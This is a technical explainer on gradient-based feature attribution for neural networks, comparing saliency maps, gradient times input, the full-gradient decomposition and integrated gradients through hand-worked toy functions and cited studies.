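# How gradient-based feature attribution methods differ: input multiplication, noise averaging and higher-order derivatives

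## What these methods compute and the choices that separate them

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a neural network by giving each input feature (such as a pixel, a word or a table column) a number for its part in that prediction. Researchers usually draw these numbers as a heatmap over the input. Gradient-based methods compute them from derivatives, which measure how fast the network's output changes as its inputs change. The best-known methods are gradient times input, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT, SmoothGrad and VarGrad.

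Attribution methods often disagree about the same network and input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that the methods ranked the features in the same order. Sarpong and Commey trace many such disagreements to mathematical choices that users rarely see. Gradient-based methods involve only a few such choices, and two functions simple enough to work through by hand illustrate most of them.

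### The output score and its gradient

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values, x, computes a score for each class, and picks the class with the highest score. Attribution methods deal with one score at a time, f(x). In most classifiers, a last step called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It matters whether f is the score before the softmax or the probability after it, since a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fell. For this reason, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the score before the softmax. If a network predicts a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, f is that quantity.

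The gradient of f at x is a list of slopes, one per feature. Each slope is the rate at which f changes when only that feature changes slightly. For f(x1, x2) = 3·x1 + x2², the gradient at the point (5, 2) is (3, 4). A small step in x1 from there changes the output by three times the step, and a small step in x2 changes it by about four times the step.

A backward pass computes all the slopes together, whereas estimating them by nudging one pixel at a time takes an extra run of the network for every pixel. A network is a long composition of simple operations, each with a slope that is easy to write down, and by the chain rule the slopes along a path multiply. The computer first runs the network forwards and stores the intermediate values. It then starts at the output with a slope of 1 and works back towards the input, multiplying by the slope of each operation and adding wherever paths meet.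 *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey, estimates that this takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating f once, and typically two to three times as much. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives four to five times as a common figure. On either estimate, the multiple does not grow with the number of pixels, though the stored values take up memory. Engineers train networks with the same procedure, called backpropagation, but training needs the slopes with respect to the network's weights, and attribution needs those with respect to its input.

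The ReLU activation function causes most of the problems discussed later. It returns its argument if positive and zero otherwise, so its slope is 1 for a positive argument and 0 for a negative one. On the backward pass, a ReLU with a negative argument therefore multiplies the incoming gradient by zero.

### Sensitivity and contribution

People who ask which features mattered may be asking about sensitivity (how the output would change if a feature changed slightly) or contribution (how much of the output a feature accounts for).

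Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, separate the two with an investment example. A linear model predicts capital after ten years as C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are the sums put into two investments. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so anyone deciding where the next dollar should go ought to choose x2. Now suppose that the investor put 100,000 dollars into x1 and 1,000 into x2. The final capital is 115,000 dollars, of which x1 accounts for 105,000 and x2 for 10,000. The ranking has flipped, and neither ranking is wrong. (Ancona and colleagues speak of "local" and "global" attribution. Elsewhere in the field "global" describes explanations of a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, so sensitivity and contribution are the safer words.)

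In images, the difference between sensitivity and contribution can look like a mistake. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers, which a network classifies correctly. The flower pixels can score high on sensitivity because changing them to restore the hidden parts of the bird would probably raise the rooster score. But the picture looks like a rooster because of the red comb and wattle, not the flowers. The prediction is based on those features, and finding them requires a measure of contribution.

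Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, tested the distinction between sensitivity and contribution on a problem where both can be computed independently. They trained a small ReLU network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations with chaotic behaviour, and computed reference sensitivities and contributions directly from the equations. They concluded that families of methods measure different quantities and do not all approximate one true explanation. They also found that the network's sensitivities and contributions could differ most from the physical references where its forecasts were best, so an attribution, which describes f, may not reflect the right physics even when f forecasts well.

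Measuring a feature's contribution requires a point of comparison. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that when people blame an event on a cause, they implicitly compare the event with what would have happened without the cause. For a network, the point of comparison is the baseline x0, a reference input that stands for absent features. The usual baseline for object recognition is a black image, all zeros. For DNA sequences, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used the background frequencies of the four letters.

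Choosing a baseline x0 also sets a total to divide among the inputs, f(x) minus f(x0). Attributions satisfy completeness if they sum to this total. In the investment example, with a baseline of no money invested, the attributions 105,000 and 10,000 sum to the full 115,000. The slopes 1.05 and 10 sum to 11.05, which is unrelated to the investor's capital because slopes measure output per unit of input, not amounts of output.

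### The saliency map

The simplest gradient-based method uses only the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues proposed it for image classifiers and called the result a saliency map. They computed the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels in one backward pass, took absolute values, and displayed them as an image. For colour images, which have three values per pixel, they kept the largest of the three absolute values.

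Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear model, whose weights measure how much each pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function can approximate it close to a given image. This approximation comes from the Taylor expansion, which writes a function near a point as a sum of terms in its successive derivatives at that point. For example, at x = 3 + h, the function x² equals 9 + 6h + h². The first-order expansion keeps only 9 + 6h, so for h = 0.1 it gives 9.6, while the true value is 9.61. Simonyan and colleagues took the first-order expansion of the class score around the image and treated its slopes as the weights of a local linear model.

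The maps carry information about where an object is. Simonyan and colleagues turned them into bounding boxes for the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge and got a top-5 error of 46.4% on the test set, using a network trained only on image labels. The winning entry, which was not restricted to labels, had an error of 29.9%.

The saliency map is an inadequate measure of how much each feature contributes to the output. Taking the absolute value removes the sign, so evidence for a class and evidence against it look the same. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) shows a more fundamental limitation by treating the squared slopes, a close relative of the map, as a Taylor expansion. The scores then divide up the difference between f(x) and the output at a second input, in effect a baseline, that is an infinitesimal step away from x. Almost all of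 the output stays in the constant term of the expansion and is not attributed to any feature.

In practice, the maps look noisy, with high values on scattered pixels that have no visible connection to the object. In the heatmaps of Samek and colleagues, a photograph of a volcano had large sensitivity values across the empty sky. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) lists several possible reasons. The scattered pixels may really be central to the network's decision, in which case the map is right even though it looks wrong to the viewer. An important feature may have a small slope at this input. Or the slopes may fluctuate so sharply with tiny changes in the input that their values at any one point mean little.

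*SmoothGrad* (2017) gives some direct evidence for the explanation that gradient maps look noisy because the gradient fluctuates sharply with small changes to the input. Its experiment tracked the gradient at a single pixel along the straight line from an image to a copy with noise too faint for a person to notice. The network classified every image along the line correctly, yet the gradient values for the pixel's red, green and blue channels changed a great deal, even as a proportion of the largest gradient value in the whole image. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) offers a theoretical reason to expect this. In networks with random weights and a single hidden layer, the gradient changes gradually as the input moves, much like a random walk. As layers are added, it comes to resemble white noise, and the correlation between the gradients at different inputs halves with each layer.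 Trained networks may behave differently, so this result makes the explanation plausible without settling it. The SmoothGrad method reduces these fluctuations by averaging the gradient over randomly perturbed copies of the image.

Backpropagation computes the slopes at x correctly, up to rounding, so the noise is not an error in the gradient. However, slopes at a single point may not be worth knowing.

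### Two functions to work by hand

Large networks hide the reasons why methods differ, so it helps to have cases where every number is easy to check. The saturating network has two inputs and one ReLU:

f(x1, x2) = 1 - ReLU(1 - x1 - x2), at x = (1.5, 0.5), with baseline x0 = (0, 0).

Shrikumar and colleagues use the same network, at slightly different inputs, to show where gradients fail, and Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-input version. The output rises with the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1 and then stays flat. At the baseline, the ReLU's argument is 1, so f(x0) = 1 - 1 = 0. At x, the argument is 1 - 2 = -1, so the ReLU returns 0 and f(x) = 1 - 0 = 1.

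The backward pass at x multiplies three slopes: -1 for subtracting the ReLU's value from 1, 0 for the ReLU itself (its argument is negative), and -1 for the input's effect on that argument. The gradient is therefore (0, 0), and the saliency map is blank even though the features raised the output from 0 to 1.

This is saturation, where a feature has changed the output but the slope at the input is zero or nearly so. The gradient (0, 0) correctly describes sensitivity, since small changes to either input leave the output at 1, but it doesn't show how much each feature contributed. Removing one feature at a time doesn't account for the total of 1 either. Setting x1 to zero lowers the output to 0.5 and setting x2 to zero changes nothing, so the two effects sum to only 0.5.

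The product function has no flat region and raises a different difficulty:

f(x1, x2) = x1·x2, at x = (2, 1), with baseline x0 = (0, 0).

The product function's output is 2 at x and 0 at the baseline. The slope for each input is the value of the other, so the gradient at x is (1, 2). The slopes change with the inputs, and second derivatives measure how they change. The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives with respect to pairs of features. For the product function, the diagonal entries are 0 because each input's slope does not depend on that input's own value. The other two entries are 1 because raising either input by 1 raises the other's slope by 1.

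By Taylor expansion around x, the output after a step of a in x1 and b in x2 is exactly 2 + a + 2b + ab. The terms a and 2b come from the gradient. The term ab comes from the Hessian and appears only when both inputs move, so it belongs to neither alone. Any method that gives one number per feature has to divide such a joint effect somehow. Sarpong and Commey use the same function at (1, 1), where integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) attributes half the output to each feature. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead, the method attributes the whole output to x2, because only x2 differs from the baseline.

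### Three questions to put to every method

The methods in this family differ mainly in three choices. A table in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (Seo, Choe and colleagues, 2018) sorts seven of the methods by similar criteria.

1. Is the slope multiplied by the input? The factor may be the feature's value or its distance from the baseline. In the investment example this one multiplication turns the slopes 1.05 and 10 into the contributions 105,000 and 10,000. It cannot rescue the saturating network, where any multiple of a zero slope is still zero.
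2. Which slope does the method use? It may be the slope at the given input, an average of slopes at many inputs, or a replacement such as a ratio of finite changes. On the saturating network the answer decides everything, because the slopes are (1, 1) at the baseline and (0, 0) at x.
3. Do higher-order derivatives enter, that is, derivatives of derivatives? They capture joint effects like the ab term of the product function. They are no cure for saturation when the method takes them at x alone: the saturating network is completely flat around x, so its derivatives of every order are zero there, and a Taylor expansion of any length around x would wrongly predict an output of 1 at the baseline too.

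For the saliency map the answers are no, the slope at the given input, and no.

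## Gradient times input: what multiplying by the input does

Gradient times input multiplies the slope of each feature by the feature's value:

attribution of feature i = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Here ∂f/∂xᵢ is the slope of the output score with respect to feature i at the given input. Like a saliency map, the method gets these slopes from a single backward pass, but it keeps their signs. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) compared it with an early version of their method, DeepLIFT, and judged that the multiplication alone improved substantially on saliency maps. In ReLU networks, gradient times input gives the same attributions as epsilon-LRP, a basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation.

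### An estimate of the change from zero

The formula comes from the first-order Taylor expansion around x, which estimates the output after a small step as f(x) plus each slope times the step in its feature. To get from x to the all-zero input, feature i has to change by -xᵢ. So

f(0) ≈ f(x) - Σ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, which rearranges to f(x) - f(0) ≈ Σ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

Each term in the last sum is one feature's attribution. The derivation uses the all-zero input as a baseline, although the user never picks one.

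For a linear model the estimate is exact, as in the investment example, where the slopes of 1.05 and 10 become contributions of 105,000 and 10,000. (Ancona and colleagues misprint the second product as 1,000, but their total of 115,000 is only right with 10,000.)

Multiplication also removes the effect of units. If the investor records x1 in thousands of dollars, its slope becomes 1,050 and its value becomes 100. x1 now ranks first by slope, although the investments have not changed, but the product is still 105,000. This is an advantage for tables whose columns mix years, dollars and percentages, because slopes in different units are not comparable.

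The multiplication also separates what Ancona and colleagues call "local" methods, which measure sensitivity, from "global" ones, which measure contribution. Someone constructing an adversarial example (an input altered very slightly to cause a wrong prediction) needs to know the sensitivity. Ancona and colleagues write that the two tasks converge only when the model is linear. In a linear model, multiplying a feature's sensitivity by its input value gives its exact contribution, but the two measures can still rank features differently. The investment model is linear, and its two rankings are opposite.

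### Where the estimate fails

On the saturating network, the gradient is zero at x, so gradient times input gives (0, 0) and misses the whole rise of 1.

On the product function, the error goes the other way. The gradient at (2, 1) is (1, 2), so the attributions are 2·1 = 2 and 1·2 = 2, which sum to 4, while the output is 2. The excess comes from the joint term ab in the Taylor expansion, 2 + a + 2b + ab, where a and b are the changes in the two inputs. Gradient times input leaves this term out. Setting both inputs to zero means a = -2 and b = -1. The first-order terms then give an output of -2, and adding ab = 2 gives the correct value of 0.

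This doubling follows from Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. If multiplying all the inputs by k multiplies the output by k to the power d, the attributions sum to exactly d times the output. For a product of two inputs, d is 2. It is also 2 for x², where the slope at x = 3 is 6, so the attribution is 18 for an output of 9. When d is 1, the attributions sum to exactly the output, and this is the case for a large class of neural networks.

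### Bias terms and the full gradient

A neuron in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies the ReLU. If all the biases are zero, doubling the input doubles the value of every neuron and therefore the output, so d is 1. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) give a short proof in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that the attributions then sum to f(x). If every input rises by a tiny fraction ε of its value, the output rises by ε·f(x), because it scales with the input. By the first-order expansion, this rise also equals ε times the sum of the products xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, so the products sum to f(x). Since f(0) is zero in such a network, gradient times input satisfies completeness with a zero baseline at any network depth.

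Most networks do have biases. Srinivas and Fleuret handle them by treating each bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The same proof then gives

f(x) = Σ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σ bⱼ · ∂f/∂bⱼ

For each bias bⱼ in the network, the second sum has one term, the bias multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to that bias. These terms add up to the difference between f(x) and the sum of the attributions. Srinivas and Fleuret call the input gradients and the bias terms together the full gradient. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) checks the identity numerically and finds an error of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is just rounding error.

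Batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal values, also shifts them by averages stored during training, and these averages act as biases. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that in practical networks they are often much larger than the explicit bias parameters.

The saturating network has two biases, the 1 outside the ReLU and the 1 inside it. At x = (1.5, 0.5) the ReLU is off, so the output rises one for one with the outer bias and does not respond to the inner bias. The bias terms are therefore 1 and 0, as Srinivas and Fleuret find for a version with one input. The full gradient accounts for the whole output of 1 but assigns it all to the outer bias, which is a constant.

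A decomposition at x alone doesn't show what the inputs did, because it divides up f(x) and not the change from the baseline, f(x) minus f(x0). At the baseline the ReLU is on, so the bias terms are 1 and -1, and the output is 0. The inputs raised the output to 1 by switching the ReLU off, which removed the -1. Srinivas and Fleuret prefer to divide up f(x), because attributing the change to the inputs would make the answer depend on the choice of baseline. But this leaves a user without a number for how much x1 contributed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, similarly describes saturation in deep networks as gradients shrinking when many ReLUs are off, with the biases then supplying a substantial part of the output.

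The explanation is weaker for functions other than ReLU networks. Srinivas and Fleuret extend the identity to these functions by defining the output minus gradient times input as an "implicit bias". For the product function, the implicit bias would be 2 - 4 = -2, which makes the sum correct, but only by definition.

Bias terms belong to neurons rather than pixels, so showing them on the image takes extra steps. In a convolutional network, the same bias acts at every position of a layer, so its terms form a small picture. To make a FullGrad map, Srinivas and Fleuret take the absolute values of these pictures and of the gradient-times-input map, rescale each to run from 0 to 1, enlarge them to the image's size and add them. The result no longer sums to the output, and it leaves out the biases of fully connected layers, which have no position in the image. In their tests on ImageNet photographs,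 blacking out the pixels that FullGrad ranked lowest changed the output less than blacking out those ranked lowest by four other maps. Gradient times input was not one of the four, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the bias terms.

Srinivas and Fleuret also prove a limit on methods that give one number per feature. A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions of input space. In each region, the output is a weighted sum of the D features plus a constant, which takes D + 1 numbers to describe, but an attribution map has only D. No map can therefore both stay constant within each region, as a pure measure of sensitivity would, and always contain enough information to recover the output. (The proof requires the scores to vary continuously with the weights and the constant, since otherwise the digits of one number could encode two.) The plain gradient does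 stay constant within each region. In a network with biases, gradient times input has neither property, because its attributions change with x inside a region and leave out the bias terms.

### Zero values and visible edges

A feature whose value is zero gets an attribution of zero, whatever its gradient. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black is encoded as 0, gradient times input can never highlight the ball.

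Higgs and colleagues found a similar effect in their network for the Lorenz-63 system. The system's state circles in one of two lobes and sometimes crosses to the other. Near the crossing point, two of the three variables are close to zero, and tiny changes in them can determine which lobe the state enters next. The slopes are largest there, but gradient times input gives the two variables small scores because it multiplies the slopes by values near zero. Across the attractor, the signed scores of the plain gradient were almost uncorrelated (-0.08 to 0.02) with those of gradient times input and its close relatives.

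The zeros are sometimes useful. Shrikumar and colleagues represent each position in a DNA sequence by four numbers, with a 1 for the letter that is present and a 0 for each of the other three. Multiplying by the input then keeps only the slope for the letter that is present. But multiplying doesn't help when the slope itself is uninformative. Their network had to detect two short patterns occurring together, and in the sequence they plot, gradient times input missed one of them.

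Multiplying by the input also adds features of the photograph to the map. Smilkov and colleagues point out that an edge between black and white in the photograph can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none. This casts some doubt on the visual improvement that Shrikumar and colleagues reported, since part of the sharpness may come from the photograph.

If a network outputs the average brightness of an image, its gradient is the same for every pixel, so the saliency map is a uniform grey. Gradient times input instead reproduces the photograph. This correctly shows how much each pixel contributes, since brighter pixels add more to the average. But if the photograph shows a dog, so will the map, and a viewer could easily conclude that the network detects dogs.

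Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, measured the effect of multiplying by the input using integrated gradients, which multiplies by the distance from a baseline. When they replaced an image classifier's weights with random ones, the maps made without the multiplication were only about half as structurally similar to the originals as the maps made with it. For a text classifier, both kinds of map lost nearly all resemblance to the originals. A word's score is a sum over the many numbers that represent it, and these numbers have no visual structure to carry over. The paper advises users to compare their maps with and without the multiplication, which takes almost no extra work.

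### Recoding the input

Take the function f = x at x = 2. The slope is 1 and the attribution is 2. Now store the same input as u = x + 1 and rewrite the function as f = u - 1. The input is now 3, the output is still 2 and the slope is still 1, but the attribution has become 3. (The bias of -1 makes up the difference, as the full-gradient identity requires.)

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, show that the same thing can happen in any network whose first layer has biases. Adding a constant shift m to every input changes each first-layer neuron's weighted sum by a fixed amount, and subtracting that amount from the neuron's bias cancels the change before the first ReLU. The modified network then has the same outputs and gradients on the shifted inputs as the original has on the unshifted ones, but gradient times input changes from xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ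 to (xᵢ + mᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Kindermans and colleagues argue that an attribution method should be unaffected by a transformation that doesn't change the model's predictions, a requirement they call input invariance.

They tested this on MNIST, a dataset of white handwritten digits on a black background, with a network of three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons. One version of the network took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other took values from -1 to 0. Both classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. Their gradient maps were identical, but their gradient-times-input maps differed. A pixel with the value 0 gets no credit, because its gradient is multiplied by 0. Those pixels are the black background in the first version and the fully white strokes in the second, where the background can receive credit.

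One can also choose the shift m so that a digit's attributions match a target picture s, by solving (xᵢ + mᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ = sᵢ. Kindermans and colleagues used a hand-drawn cat as the target and limited the shift to between -0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the attribution map, although the network classified digits exactly as before. An attacker would need to control both the preprocessing and the first-layer biases, so I would not read this mainly as a security problem. The more ordinary worry is that engineers often shift inputs for harmless reasons. Kindermans and colleagues note that people would spot a cat in a heatmap but might not notice a similar distortion in audio or text.

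### Contribution relative to a reference

Both attributions in the recoding problem are correct because they measure changes from different reference inputs. As Higgs and colleagues put it, any division of a prediction into contributions is relative to some reference input. For f = x, the reference is x = 0 in the original coding and u = 0, which is the same as x = -1, in the other. Going from x = 0 to x = 2 raises the output by 2, and going from x = -1 to x = 2 raises it by 3.

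Moving the reference along with the data removes the discrepancy, as this explanation predicts. The reference x = 0 becomes u = 1 in the new coding, and multiplying the slope by the distance from it gives (3 - 1)·1 = 2. Any constant shift mᵢ cancels in the same way, because (xᵢ + mᵢ) - (x0ᵢ + mᵢ) = xᵢ - x0ᵢ.

The experiments of Kindermans and colleagues fit this too. When they tested integrated gradients on the recoded digits, the maps changed with an all-zero baseline but stayed the same with a black image, which they defined as the lowest pixel value in the recoded dataset. They then added a checkerboard pattern to every image, and both baselines failed. A black image with the checkerboard added is a checkerboard, but their rule still produced a uniform image, so the baseline had not shifted with the data. One method, PatternAttribution, gave the same maps under every shift they tried.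 It derives its reference from how inputs and outputs vary together in the data, which adding a constant doesn't affect.

So the reply is mathematically sound, but the user still has to find a reference worth comparing with, and gradient times input makes it easy to overlook that there is one. In the raw Lorenz-63 coordinates, the reference is the all-zero state, which the system never visits. Subtracting the average from each variable, a routine step before training, moves the reference to the average state, so a variable near its average gets little credit. Higgs and colleagues find this reasonable, although they warn that the average may not be a realistic state either. In both cases, how the data were prepared determines what the attributions mean.

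Choosing an explicit reference only partly helps with the black ball. With a white image as the reference, the ball can get credit and the background gets none, which is consistent because pixels that match the reference can't account for a difference from it. But the network may have recognised the ball by its contrast with the background. With a single-colour reference, black and white pixels can both get credit only if the reference is grey, and then a ball of the same grey would get none.

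Nor does a better reference correct the slope: on the saturating network, the attributions are (0, 0) for every baseline.

### The multiplication as a software setting

Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods, lets the user turn the multiplication off for some methods. Its *Integrated Gradients* page describes a setting called multiply_by_inputs, which is on by default and multiplies the result by the inputs minus the baselines. If the user supplies no baseline, the library uses zero. A similar setting for hidden layers multiplies by the difference between two sets of activations. Attribution patching also uses this kind of product to study a network's internal parts.

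In Captum's source code, gradient times input always multiplies the gradient by the raw input and accepts no baseline. Users have to call a separate method, Saliency, to get only the gradient, and have to shift the inputs or do the multiplication by hand to use a reference other than zero.

The documentation follows Ancona and colleagues in calling the result "local" without the multiplication and "global" with it. "Local" is misleading for integrated gradients, because without the multiplication the method returns an average of the slopes between the baseline and the input, which can be well above zero even when the slope at the input is zero.

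## Integrated gradients: averaging the gradient on the way from a baseline

Gradient times input fails on the saturating network because it uses the slope at x, where the output has already stopped rising. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017, uses the average slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

attribution of feature i = (xᵢ - x0ᵢ) · ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x0 + t·(x - x0)) dt, with t running from 0 to 1

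The integral is the average of feature i's slope along the line. For a photograph with a black baseline, the images along the line brighten gradually from black to the full photograph, and at t = 0.3 every pixel has 30% of its final brightness.

For the saturating network, the line from (0, 0) to (1.5, 0.5) is (1.5t, 0.5t), with t going from 0 to 1. The inputs sum to 2t, so their sum reaches 1 halfway along. Both slopes are 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so each averages 0.5. The attributions are 1.5·0.5 = 0.75 and 0.5·0.5 = 0.25, which add up to the output's total rise of 1.

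On the product function, the line consists of the points (2t, t). The slope for x1 is x2, which averages 0.5 along the line, and the slope for x2 is x1, which averages 1. The attributions are 2·0.5 = 1 and 1·1 = 1. They sum to the output of 2, whereas the gradient times input attributions summed to 4.

### Completeness and the finite sum

For any baseline x0, the attributions sum to f(x) - f(x0). To see why, let g(t) be the output at the point x0 + t·(x - x0). By the chain rule, g changes at the rate Σ (xᵢ - x0ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the partial derivatives evaluated at that point. Integrating this rate from t = 0 to t = 1 gives g(1) - g(0), which is f(x) - f(x0). Integrating each feature's term separately gives that feature's attribution, so the attributions add up to the same total.

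This lets users read attributions as shares of the prediction score. For one molecule in a drug-screening network, Sundararajan and colleagues found that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs contributed -3%.

The proof requires the slopes to exist almost everywhere on the line. A ReLU network has kinks, but the line usually crosses them at isolated points, which don't affect an average. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give max(x1, x2) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) as an exception. Every point on that line lies on the kink, so integrated gradients is undefined. Software would still return an answer, but it could depend on how the programmer writes the maximum. If a library sets the ReLU's slope at zero to 0, it attributes the whole output to x2 when the maximum is written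 as ReLU(x1 - x2) + x2, and to x1 when it is written as ReLU(x2 - x1) + x1.

In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over m evenly spaced points:

(xᵢ - x0ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x0 + (k/m)·(x - x0)), with k running from 1 to m

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the integral, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was so nonlinear. They advise users to compare the sum of the attributions with f(x) - f(x0) and add points if the two disagree. On the saturating network, 20 points give a sum of 0.90 and 100 points give 0.98. Each point needs its own forward and backward pass, so integrated gradients costs tens or hundreds of times as much as a saliency map. (DeepLIFT can serve as an approximation that needs only one pass.)

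### The second derivatives inside the average

Integrated gradients only ever computes first derivatives, but it computes them at many points, and the differences between them carry information about higher-order derivatives. To see this, write d for x - x0 and H for the Hessian at x. The point a fraction s of the way back from x to the baseline is x - s·d. By Taylor expansion, the gradient at that point is the gradient at x, minus s·Hd, plus terms in third and higher derivatives. The average of s between 0 and 1 is ½, so

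integrated gradients = (x - x0) · [gradient - ½·H(x - x0) + further terms]

where the multiplication outside the bracket is feature by feature.

On the product function, d is (2, 1) and the gradient is (1, 2). Multiplying the Hessian by d also gives (1, 2), and half of that is (0.5, 1). Subtracting this from the gradient leaves (0.5, 1) in the bracket, and multiplying by d gives (1, 1), as before. The third derivatives of this function are zero, so there are no further terms. Gradient times input keeps only the first term in the bracket, which is why it counted the joint effect twice.

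The expansion also shows how the method divides joint effects. In *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) derive the rule for terms of every order. A feature's share of a term is the number of times it appears as a factor, divided by the total number of factors. The two inputs therefore split x1·x2 equally, but x1 gets two thirds of x1²·x2. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of x1¹⁰⁰·x2 with a zero baseline, where x1 gets 100/101 of the output at (2, 2). They consider this fairer than the equal split that the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, would give. Under either rule, a single score per feature can't show how much of that score comes from joint effects. Integrated Hessians, a later method, gives separate scores to pairs of features.

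The expansion fails on the saturating network, where every derivative at x is zero but the average slope is 0.5, because the line crosses a kink halfway along. Deng and colleagues avoid kinks by replacing the ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that, as the softplus gets sharper, the softplus network's integrated gradients approach those of the ReLU network, provided that the line doesn't run along a kink. But with a sharp softplus the first few derivatives at x are almost zero, so a short expansion would still miss the rise. Integrated gradients includes the rise because the line passes through the region where the slope is 1.

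### Networks where the average changes nothing

The averaging has no effect if the gradient is constant along the line. This is true of linear models, and *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) shows that it is also true of ReLU networks without bias terms if the baseline is zero. Every neuron in such a network scales with the input, so no ReLU switches on or off between zero and x. The gradient therefore stays the same, and integrated gradients equals gradient times input.

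More generally, for the homogeneous functions in Euler's theorem, integrated gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient times input divided by the power d. For the product function, d is 2, so the gradient times input attributions of (2, 2) become (1, 1).

Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers on ImageNet, each with and without bias terms, and measured how much gradient times input differed from integrated gradients. Accuracy here is the share of images for which the correct class was among the network's top five predictions.

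| Network | Difference with biases | Difference without biases | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.0% | 1.2% | 79.21% | 78.54% |
| VGG16 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 90.44% | 90.25% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.8% | 0.0% | 92.56% | 91.12% |

The small remaining differences come from approximating the integral with a finite sum. Removing the biases lowered accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points, which surprised Hesse and colleagues because earlier work had suggested that biases matter a lot. They still advise testing each network first, since a network without biases always outputs zero for a zero input. The equality applies to the score before the softmax, not to the probability after it.

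These networks let us measure the effect of multiplying by the input separately from the effect of averaging. Hesse and colleagues blurred the pixels that each method ranked lowest and recorded how high the class score stayed. On AlexNet without biases, the plain gradient scored 3.87, about the same as a random ranking (3.81), while gradient times input and integrated gradients with 128 points both scored 7.38. So on this measure, the whole improvement over the plain gradient came from the multiplication. However, the plain gradient did slightly better on one of the paper's four measures.

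### Choosing one baseline or many

With any other baseline, or with biases, the slopes can change along the line, and the choice of baseline matters. On the saturating network, the output is already 1 at a baseline of (1, 0) and stays at 1 all the way to x, so both attributions are zero.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose score is close to zero, so that the attributions add up to nearly the whole output. The baseline should also contain no signal of its own. A tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope could give it an elephant score of zero, but attributions measured from that image might reflect the peculiarities of the baseline rather than the elephant. For text, they use the all-zero vector, which doesn't correspond to any word. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so zero is the natural limit for an unimportant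 word.

Even with a neutral baseline, integrated gradients favours features that are far from it, as the black ball example showed. Deng and colleagues consider a baseline made by adding the same constant to every pixel of the input, so that all the distances are equal. This removes the bias, but the model usually gives the shifted image nearly the same output as the original, so there is almost no difference to attribute.

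The choice of baseline has a large effect on test scores. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs using a measure called DiffID. DiffID adds pixels in order of attribution and tracks the network's confidence, then removes pixels in the same order and subtracts the second result from the first. Integrated gradients scored 0.16 with a zero image, 0.27 with an image of the average colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

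Erion and colleagues proposed expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines from a dataset instead of using one. With the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) in equal proportion, the saturating network's attributions are the average of (0.75, 0.25) and (0, 0), which is (0.375, 0.125). They sum to 0.5, the output at x minus the average output at the baselines. Averaging makes the result less dependent on any single baseline, but each feature's contribution is now relative to a typical example rather than to the feature's absence.

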